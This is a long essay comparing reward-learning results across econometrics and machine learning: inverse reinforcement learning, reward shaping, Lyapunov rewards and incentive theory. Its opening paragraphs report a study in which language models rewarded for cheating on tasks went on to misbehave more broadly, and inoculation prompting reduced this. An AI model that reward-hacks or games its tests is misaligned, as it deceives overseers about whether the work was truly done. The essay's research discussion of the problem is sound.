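Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but did not fully remove its misbehaviour in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated in nearly every case, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. They attribute the effect to the model having learned from its training text to associate cheating with bad character, an association that is broken when cheating is permitted.

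An incentive can weaken a person's other reasons to act, an effect economists call motivation crowding. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment in Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual and came to see the fine as the price of extra care. Psychologists had found in the 1970s that children who drew pictures expecting a prize drew less afterwards, when no prize was on offer.

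Both the day-care fine and inoculation prompting change what an act means to the person or program that performs it. But the fine made late pickups more common, whereas models given permission to cheat did so about as often as before and misbehaved less in other ways. Crowding research mainly measures whether people will do less of a rewarded task for its own sake. It does not predict that someone rewarded for cheating on a test will later sabotage a colleague's work. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory of 1972 may be a closer precedent. It holds that people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, so someone told to cheat should infer less about their own character than someone who chose to. This is only a resemblance, since nobody has shown that a language model draws such inferences about itself.

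Part of the finding also had a precedent within machine learning. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it broadly misaligned. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Anthropic's researchers extended this work from models that imitated examples to models that learned to cheat through rewards.

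| Result | Nearest precedent | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between rewards (EPIC and STARC) | Baker's angle between a measure and its value | Shaping doesn't count, and STARC bounds the loss from both sides for all policies |
| Over-optimisation curves | The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse | Formulas for the rise and fall of true reward, tested on language models |
| Map of ambiguities | Marschak's principle, partial identification, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues' condition | One classification for several kinds of data and several uses |
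| Wider misalignment from reward hacking | Motivation crowding; Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code | Rewarded cheating leads to unrelated misbehaviour, and permission to cheat reduces it |

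## Who knew of the earlier work, and when

Later authors often describe inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and structural estimation as separate inventions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) says their methods were "developed independently in machine learning and economics", and Rawat and Rust write of "independent origins". The methods were largely independent, but one of the founders of IRL had cited economists' work on structural estimation before proposing an algorithm.

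### The question crossed over before the methods

The computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Two years earlier, he had outlined the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), a three-page paper with 23 references. One is a 1978 article by the economist Thomas Sargent, who estimated firms' demand for labour assuming that they plan ahead. Another is a 1994 manuscript in which Rust asked whether people behave as Bellman's principle of optimality implies. Russell also cited Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives, along with studies of horses' gaits, foraging bees and birdsong, but he did not cite Kalman.

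Russell therefore knew of econometric work on sequential decisions before machine learning had its first IRL algorithm. The econometricians' methods took much longer to reach the field. Ng and Russell's linear program treats behaviour as optimal given the recorded state alone, whereas Rust had allowed in 1987 for circumstances that Harold Zurcher knew but the records left out. Bayesian IRL brought in the softmax formula in 2007. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* brought in Hotz and Miller's 1993 method for avoiding repeatedly solving the decision problem in 2017, 19 years after Russell's citations.

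*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) has a subsection on the link between maximum-entropy methods and economics. Crediting Rust's 1994 work, it explains that economists had reached the same form of policy by "a completely different analysis" that added random shocks to otherwise optimal behaviour. It adds that the connections between structural estimation, inverse optimal control and IRL "deserve much deeper investigation and better cross-fertilization between communities".

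In 2021, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* reported "previously unknown connections" between the two fields. This is compatible with the 2018 statement, because the 2018 work connects the models and the later paper connects the procedures for fitting them.

### A rediscovery in 2024

In 2024, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues derived the softmax policy of IRL by assuming that people maximise a utility with Gumbel shocks. Rawat and Rust comment in a footnote that Pitombeira-Neto's group did so independently, "rediscovering the DDC [dynamic discrete choice] approach". Rust is judging whether others repeated Rust's own work, but the order of the results is not in doubt, since Rust's bus study had appeared 37 years earlier.

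Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues knew the economics of choice well enough to start from random utility, the economists' theory of one-off choices. But they missed Rust's extension of it to choices over time, which built on McFadden's work, and made the same extension themselves.

They could also have found the link without reading an economics journal. By 2024 it had been in the machine-learning literature for at least six years, and the 2017 paper had used an econometric estimator for IRL. This fits Merton's point that publishing a finding does not ensure that people use it.

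### Shaping and Lyapunov functions

The notes *Reward Shaping* say that Ng and colleagues "re-established" the transformation that Porteus had published 24 years before. That word doesn't show whether Ng and colleagues had read Porteus. They did look beyond machine learning, since their abstract credits utility theory for the other harmless change to a reward, multiplying it by a positive number.

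Suga's continuous-time result, which predates Porteus's, also anticipated part of a later extension. Porteus considered only potentials that stay the same over time, as did Ng and colleagues. According to the notes, the extension to time-varying potentials is due to Devlin and Kudenko in 2012. Suga had already allowed functions of both state and time in 1967, but only for systems without randomness or discounting.

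Reinforcement-learning researchers were quicker to take up Lyapunov functions. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Perkins and Barto cited a 1960 paper by Kalman and Bertram that applied these functions to discrete-time systems. They also noted that Lyapunov functions already had well-known uses in artificial intelligence, in 1980s proofs that certain neural networks settle into a stable state.

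Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions to restrict the learner's choices, not to change its reward, and they did not connect the functions to reward shaping. In their simplest case, every available action lowers the function by at least a fixed amount, so even a learner that chooses at random reaches the target.

For discounted problems, the control theorists came second, since the earliest paper that Zanon and Gros credit appeared 17 years after the shaping theorem.

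### Incentives

Researchers connected reward design to the economics of incentives early in the study of reward hacking. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues grouped reward hacking with other "accidents", in which a system produces harmful results that its designer did not intend. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described such failures as a version of the principal–agent problem, in which one party must get another to act on its behalf. They also treated algorithmic fairness and the design of off-switches as alignment problems, although AI researchers had studied them under separate names.

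Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the 2018 paper that applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to a self-driving car, and then co-wrote the 2021 theorem on attributes missing from a reward. At least one of the theorem's two authors therefore already knew the model, so the theorem counts as an extension of earlier work rather than a rediscovery.

### The record

For each pair of results, the table gives the number of years between them and either a citation or a later acknowledgement of the link. Earlier acknowledgements may exist.

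| Earlier result | Later result | Years apart | Citation or acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman's inverse problem (1964) | Ng and Russell's linear program (2000) | 36 | Not among Russell's references in 1998; *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* connects the two fields in 2018 |
| McFadden's derivation of the logit (1974) | Christiano and colleagues' reward model (2017) | 43 | Not cited, though they cited Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Shepard |
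| Porteus's transformation (1975) | The shaping theorem (1999) | 24 | *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus in 2023 |
| Rust's bus study (1987) | Ng and Russell's linear program (2000) | 13 | Russell cites other work by Rust, and Sargent, in 1998 |
| Rust's bus study (1987) | Maximum causal entropy (2010) | 23 | *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* explains the link in 2018 |
| Rust's bus study (1987) | Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues' derivation (2024) | 37 | Rawat and Rust call it a rediscovery in 2026 |
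| Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model (1991) | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem (2021) | 30 | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the model in 2018 |
| Hotz and Miller's inversion (1993) | Direct preference optimization (2023) | 30 | Not cited; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces the method back to McFadden and Rust in 2026 |
| Magnac and Thesmar's identification theorem (2002) | Cao and colleagues' theorem (2021) | 19 | Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain call it a rediscovery in 2025 |

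The gaps measure how long each earlier result was available, not how long anyone overlooked it. Hotz and Miller's inversion was 30 years old when Rafailov and colleagues used its simplest case to train language models, but for most of that time nobody had such models to train. The delay between the later result and the acknowledgement is better evidence of how well researchers in these fields were reading each other's work. That delay was about 24 years for shaping and eight for maximum causal entropy, but only four for Cao and colleagues' theorem and three for direct preference optimization.

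### What econometricians took from machine learning

Econometricians were also slow to use methods from reinforcement learning. Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning in 1988, a year after Rust's bus study. The earliest examples Rawat and Rust give of reinforcement learning inside a structural estimator date from 2009, when Imai and colleagues and, separately, Norets developed Bayesian methods for DDC models. These methods draw a series of trial rewards and update the action values alongside the draws, so they don't have to solve the whole decision problem again for each draw.

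In 2025, Adusumilli and Eckardt built an estimator around temporal-difference learning. They argued that the older estimators lose their advantage as the transition model becomes richer. That year, Khwaja and Srivastava combined temporal-difference learning with a 1994 method that estimates values by simulating possible futures.

Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2023) brought adversarial training into econometrics. To apply it to the buses, an analyst would guess Zurcher's costs and simulate bus histories from that guess. The analyst would then adjust the costs until a classifier did no better than chance at telling the simulated histories from the real ones.

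Econometricians already had a related technique, the method of simulated moments, which McFadden proposed in 1989. An analyst picks some averages, such as the mileage at replacement, and looks for costs that reproduce them. The precision of the estimates depends on which averages the analyst picks. Kaji and colleagues showed that, with enough data, using a logistic classifier is equivalent to matching averages with the best possible weights. If the economic model is correct, the estimates are then as precise as those from maximum likelihood. Rawat and Rust use this econometric result to explain why adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method, works on large problems.

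Neural networks arrived more recently. Luo and Sang (2024) estimate the rewards together with a flexible approximation of the values, which can be a neural network. They maximise the likelihood minus a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation. Nguyen (2025) developed a related estimator and addressed the calculation of standard errors, which matters more to econometricians than to most machine-learning researchers. Standard errors depend on how the fitted network would change if the reward parameters changed slightly. Calculating this directly requires a second derivative for every pair of weights, which means a trillion of them for a network with a million weights. Nguyen avoided this with equilibrium propagation, which Rawat and Rust credit to a paper Zucchet and Sacramento published only three years earlier.

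Liang and colleagues (2025) combined the fields in a different order. They trained a deep adversarial IRL model on people's daily travel decisions, then fitted a multinomial logit to the probabilities it predicted. The logit is easier to interpret because its coefficients describe travellers' preferences directly.

Economists have also adopted the shaping theorem. Rawat and Rust credit Ng and colleagues, along with Hotz and Miller, Rust, and Magnac and Thesmar, with showing that choices alone do not determine rewards.

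### Why the links were hard to see

Differences in terminology are part of the explanation. Rust derived a "smoothed" Bellman equation in 1988, and machine-learning researchers later called it "soft". In reinforcement learning, a method that learns from recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities is "model-free", but econometricians often call methods that use such records "model-based", because they could estimate the probabilities from the records. The name "inverse reinforcement learning" also obscures the link to control theory, because reinforcement learning usually treats the system's dynamics as unknown, whereas many inverse methods take them as given, as Kalman did.

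Vocabulary is only part of the explanation, though, because the title of Rust's 1988 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, would not have put off a control theorist. The derivations also differed. A reader who knew that Ziebart and colleagues maximised entropy had no obvious reason to look for a paper about a mechanic with private information, and would have seen the connection only in the final equations.

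The two fields also published in different places. Magnac and Thesmar's theorem appeared in *Econometrica* and Hotz and Miller's inversion in the *Review of Economic Studies*, while Russell's outline and the shaping theorem appeared at machine-learning conferences. Both fields had still inherited dynamic programming from Bellman, and Merton thought that researchers who share tools and problems will often make the same discovery.

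Econometricians and IRL researchers also had different aims, which gave them another reason not to read each other's work. Econometricians need accurate estimates and a measure of their uncertainty, while IRL researchers mostly want a machine that performs a task well. The classical econometric estimators are practical for the 90 mileage intervals in Rust's paper but not for a robot with continuous joint angles. A roboticist who found the paper in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that the method was unusable, even though the theory applied.

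Other fields have such barriers too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists had themselves been urged to learn from legal scholars how law and custom fill the gaps in contracts. Their own collaboration spanned these fields, since Hadfield-Menell worked in computer science and Hadfield held posts in law and economics.

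## What earlier awareness would have changed

Overlooking an earlier result harms a field only if the result would have helped. Showing this requires evidence that researchers could have used the result with the data and computers they had, that they later ran into the problem it solves, and that something measurable improved once someone introduced it. It also requires accounting for what the researchers did instead, since they may have found another way to deal with the problem.

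### Estimating rewards without repeated planning

Hotz and Miller published their shortcut in 1993, but the first IRL researchers could not have used it. The shortcut depends on the log of the ratio of two choice frequencies. Ng and Russell assumed in 2000 that the observed agent always takes the best action, which makes every frequency 0 or 1 and the log infinite.

The shortcut became usable in 2007, when Bayesian IRL introduced softmax choice. Machine-learning researchers clearly wanted something like it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* describes three methods they devised between 2010 and 2012 to avoid repeated planning. One worked only for MDPs whose Bellman equation can be rewritten as a linear one, another needed a baseline policy that is usually unknown, and the third allowed only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

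*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, by Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, compared the 1993 method with the maximum-entropy method in 2017. In its Gridworld task, an agent walks past obstacles to a target while wind pushes it to a random neighbouring cell 30% of the time. In Objectworld, a neural network learns a reward that depends on the distances to coloured objects. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues made a similar comparison in the 2021 paper and added Mountain Car, with the car's position and speed divided into 10,000 states.

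| Task | Year | Maximum entropy (seconds) | CCP (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 32 × 32 | 2017 | 584 | 271 | 2 |
| Gridworld, 128 × 128 | 2017 | 15,062 | 3,119 | 5 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32, two colours | 2017 | 9,116 | 1,580 | 6 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32, two colours | 2021 | 639 | 14 | 46 |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64, four colours | 2021 | 10,699 | 104 | 103 |
| Mountain Car | 2021 | 4,196 | 194 | 22 |

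The speed-up on the same Objectworld grid was 6-fold in 2017 and 46-fold in 2021, probably partly because the 2017 program still calculated the agent's expected visits to each state at every step, while the 2021 program did most of this calculation in advance.

Both studies also compared the CCP shortcut with a slow version of the maximum-entropy method, which solved the soft Bellman equation by repeated passes. Sharma and colleagues found that the slow version's running time rose almost exponentially as they increased the discount factor, while the shortcut's hardly changed. Rust had used Newton's method for this step in 1987, so IRL researchers might have gained some of the speed by borrowing Newton's method alone.

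The CCP method needs more data than the maximum-entropy method, matching the expert in Objectworld after about 40 demonstrations rather than about 20. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, this is because a method that matches feature totals learns something about every obstacle when the expert avoids one, whereas the CCP method must first estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state.

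On a map with three features, the maximum-entropy method did well with few demonstrations, while the CCP method did badly. The maximum-entropy method lost this advantage in Mountain Car because every state had its own feature. All the methods did badly there with few demonstrations and about equally well with 400. Aguirregabiria and Mira's iterated version of the CCP method was 7 to 31 times as fast as the maximum-entropy method, but it also did badly on the three-feature map with few demonstrations.

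Earlier awareness would almost certainly have made IRL experiments on small, well-recorded problems several times faster for up to ten years. It probably wouldn't have changed the field's direction. By 2016 guided cost learning was already handling continuous problems without full planning, by improving the policy for only a few iterations between reward updates, as Rawat and Rust describe.

### Rewards that transfer

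Magnac and Thesmar published their anchor in 2002, sixteen years before Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial IRL as a way to learn rewards for use in new environments. They stated the conditions for their theorem, and the main one, that the reward depends only on the state, is also an identifying assumption. It means that all actions in a state earn the same reward.

In the workshop example, a state-only reward that assigns 1.1 more per day to a working machine than to a broken one fits the foreman's record perfectly. But it predicts that he would run an unbreakable machine hard on 50% of days, when the true figure is 98%, and a machine that always breaks under hard running on 23%, when the true figure is under 1%. Correct anchors give the right predictions, but wrong ones can give even worse predictions than the state-only reward, so an anchor helps only when the analyst has good reason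 to believe it.

Some evidence suggests that anchored models can predict well. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues' model of fiction readers, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. The model's anchor is the reader's option to stop. A robot moving its joints has no obvious equivalent, and the experiment does not show how well a state-only reward would have predicted the same change.

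Identification theorems also assume unlimited data. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that the usual conditions for transfer are not enough with finite data, because the error also depends on how different the training environments are.

Knowing about anchors would probably have made claims about transferable rewards more precise. Researchers might have stated earlier which rewards they were assuming, and might have tested action-dependent rewards before *Deep PQR* used anchors in 2020. It is much less certain that robots would have adapted better.

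### Shaping and stability

Knowing Porteus's work would have added little to the shaping theorem, because the theorem's new part was its converse. Knowing Porteus's purpose might have helped more, because in planning a potential acts as a better starting guess. A reader who saw this in 1999 might have anticipated Wiewiora's 2003 result on initial values in Q-learning by up to four years.

A related idea is that an error common to all states doesn't affect decisions, as with the 45 in the workshop example. According to Rawat and Rust, Nguyen used this idea in 2025 to obtain more accurate policies, subtracting the error at one reference state from the errors elsewhere when fitting a neural network. Rawat and Rust connect this with a textbook method for average rewards, not with Porteus.

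Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions in 2002, so lack of awareness was not the obstacle. It is less clear whether rewards based on these functions were practical before deep learning. Westenbroek and colleagues note that no general procedure exists for designing a control Lyapunov function by hand for a nonlinear system, although engineers have methods for robot arms and some walking robots. An engineer in 2002 could have designed the function that Westenbroek and colleagues used for their four-legged robot, because it came from a crude linear model of a machine with 18 degrees of freedom. The cart and pole has only four state variables, so an engineer could have computed a value function on a grid instead of learning one.

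Their theory also suggests that such rewards could have helped older and weaker learning algorithms. Suppose a policy's long-run cost exceeds the optimum by at most δ times the state-dependent part of the stage cost. The policy still stabilises the system if

C + δ < 1/(1 − γ)

where C is the earlier bound on the optimal cost-to-go, relative to that part of the stage cost. With γ = 0.95 the right-hand side is 20. If C is 18, the learner must keep δ below 2. If a good Lyapunov term lowers C to 5, δ can be anything below 15, so a much worse policy is good enough.

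Lyapunov-based rewards could plausibly have worked on robot arms and other small machines in the 2000s, but the evidence dates from 2022 and relies on modern learning algorithms. For complicated robots learning from real data, these rewards were probably impractical much before 2022. Confidence in both judgements is low because no comparison with the older algorithms exists.

### Incomplete proxies

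A machine-learning researcher who read Holmstrom and Milgrom on the multitask model in 2000 would have learned to expect agents to neglect whatever their reward omits. They would not have found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem there, because it does not follow from the model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy also has a different origin. The person replaces the proxy at regular intervals, considering how the robot has allocated resources so far. In their example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

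Suppose four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, totaling 16. If a system rewards only the first two, each rises to about 7.1, and if the others fall to 0, the total drops to 14.1. The best allocation sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. The designer can approach it by rewarding the two lowest attributes briefly, then checking again and changing the reward if necessary. This works because raising a low attribute slightly uses less of the limit than lowering a high one by the same amount frees.

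Work on incomplete contracts anticipated this remedy more closely than the multitask model did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that drafters sometimes leave a gap in a contract for a third party with better information to fill. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite this connection.

Wang and Huang borrowed more directly from the multitask model. In their formula, wider evaluation and better internalised aims are what economists call substitutes, because each improvement is less valuable when the other is already in place. For instance, a system that fully shares the designer's aims gains nothing from wider evaluation. Yet Wang and Huang conclude that the two are complements, so developers should improve both together.

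The software library *reward-lens* (2026) turns the distortion index into a tool. A user lists the qualities that matter and labels each test with the qualities it covers. A quality that no test covers gets a distortion of 1, and the best-covered quality gets 0. This could reveal omissions before training. Because it measures only coverage, it would miss a reward that gives too much weight to a covered quality, an error that Wang and Huang's index was meant to detect.

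The library also multiplies distortion by a rule-of-thumb factor for the number of tools and caps the result at 1. With ten tools, the factor is about 6.6, so a quality with 80% of the best coverage gets the same score of 1 as one that nobody tests.

Agency theory has had a clearer use where someone is actually paid for hidden effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a 2023 model by Saig and colleagues in which a client pays someone to train a classifier. The cheapest contract pays according to whether measured performance passes a threshold. With two possible levels of effort, finding that contract is closely related to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best statistical test between two hypotheses.

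If researchers working on AI rewards had known about the multitask model, they would very probably have had better terms much earlier. Someone might also have studied incomplete proxies formally before 2021. The case that knowing the model would have led to the theorem or to a working remedy is weak.

### What separate work achieved

The strongest reason to doubt that borrowing these methods earlier would have helped is that they were built for other problems. A robot with ten state variables, each divided into ten intervals, has ten billion states. A million recorded steps can visit at most 0.01% of them, so the choice frequencies that Hotz and Miller's method requires are missing for almost every state.

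Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, argue that this makes CCP estimates biased, and that Aguirregabiria and Mira's repetitions reduce the bias only with considerable computation. Their method alternates between improving the policy once and adjusting the reward once. They prove that halving the tolerated error takes at most about four times as many steps, even when the reward is a non-linear function of its parameters. In their tests, the method's rewards also led to better policies in a new environment than rewards from existing IRL methods did. The method assumes known transition probabilities or fresh samples from the environment.

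Agency theory has a similar limitation, since its formulas for the best wage depend on an employee's dislike of effort and risk.

Separate work also produced soft Q-learning, a method that the economists' model gave little reason to look for. A learner that always takes the action that currently looks best may never discover a better one, so in 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues added entropy to the learner's reward to keep it trying every action. Rawat and Rust trace the method to Ziebart and colleagues' work on maximum entropy. In the economists' model, the same term represents circumstances that the analyst cannot see, so it gives no obvious reason to make a robot act randomly.

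Later methods needed contributions from both economics and machine learning. GLADIUS, which Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain proposed in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), takes the economists' anchor rewards as an input. To correct for unpredictable outcomes, it uses a method that reinforcement-learning researchers published in 2008. Econometricians now also use temporal-difference learning and adversarial training, which came from machine learning.

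This is a good argument against wishing that IRL had simply adopted econometrics in 2000, but it does little to justify the delay in estimation, because using Hotz and Miller's shortcut in 2008 would not have stopped anyone from studying entropy.

### Could early borrowing have done harm?

Econometricians often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions match the actual frequencies. Suppose the foreman believes that hard running breaks the machine 40% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. He then runs it hard on 53% of days instead of 34%. An observer who assumes the foreman knows the true figure will mistake his wrong belief for a preference and infer that hard running earns 11 instead of 10. A policy that maximises this inferred reward always runs the machine hard, which under the true rewards is worth 56.55 instead of 60.

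Econometricians stated this assumption openly, while IRL researchers often made it without saying so. Borrowing from econometrics might therefore have reinforced the problem but would not have created it. Rawat and Rust describe work by cognitive scientists, beginning in 2009, that went further. It treats understanding other people as planning in reverse, and some of its models allow a person to act on a false belief. Rawat and Rust add that neither econometrics nor IRL has much work on people who cannot find the best plan, or who settle for one that is good enough.

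Early borrowers might also have copied the habit of setting anchor rewards to zero, with the errors described above.

### Ideas that still seem untried

A fair speed comparison of IRL methods would use Newton's method for the inner loop of the maximum-entropy program. Researchers could rerun the 2021 comparison with this change, on the same grids and at several discount factors. If most of the CCP method's speed-up disappears, the field mainly lacked a better solver, and the CCP method was less important than the table suggests.

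IRL researchers could use Kalouptsidi and colleagues' condition to identify which predictions depend on an arbitrary choice among rewards. To test it, they could start with a small grid task and several rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. They would use the condition to sort possible changes to the environment into safe and unsafe ones, then train a policy on each reward after each change. With exact data, the predictions from the different rewards should agree after every safe change. It is unclear how well this sorting works when neural networks learn the rewards from limited data.

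Porteus's bounds could help check learned value functions. The usual error bound is the largest mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, divided by 1 − γ. For the workshop estimates of 15 and 5, the mismatch is 4.5 in both states, so this bound allows an error of 45 in either direction. Porteus's bounds keep the sign of each mismatch and give the exact values. With a neural network, one can check only a sample of states and may miss the largest or smallest mismatch. A first test should use problems with known solutions and count how often the sampled bounds fail.

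Beliefs and rewards might be easier to separate if people first performed a task with a known reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves by assuming that a server wants only to win the game. A robotics researcher could pay volunteers a stated amount for each success, infer how they think the robot's controls work, and use those beliefs to infer their preferences in a second task. The researcher could then test whether this predicts the volunteers' later choices better than assuming that they understand the controls perfectly.

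Wang and Huang's index needs a test in which researchers calculate it before training and measure every quality afterwards, including those the reward leaves out. The same experiment could compare different numbers of tools, as Wang and Huang propose. Comparing the results with a simple count of tests per quality would show whether the index adds anything.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does those that are hard to measure. Strong incentives for the first worker then can't draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. For AI, one model could write code and be rewarded for passing tests, while another, trained without that reward, revises the code for readability. Researchers could compare this pair with a single model that does both jobs using the same total computation. Programmers who don't know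 which system wrote the code could judge how easy it is to maintain.
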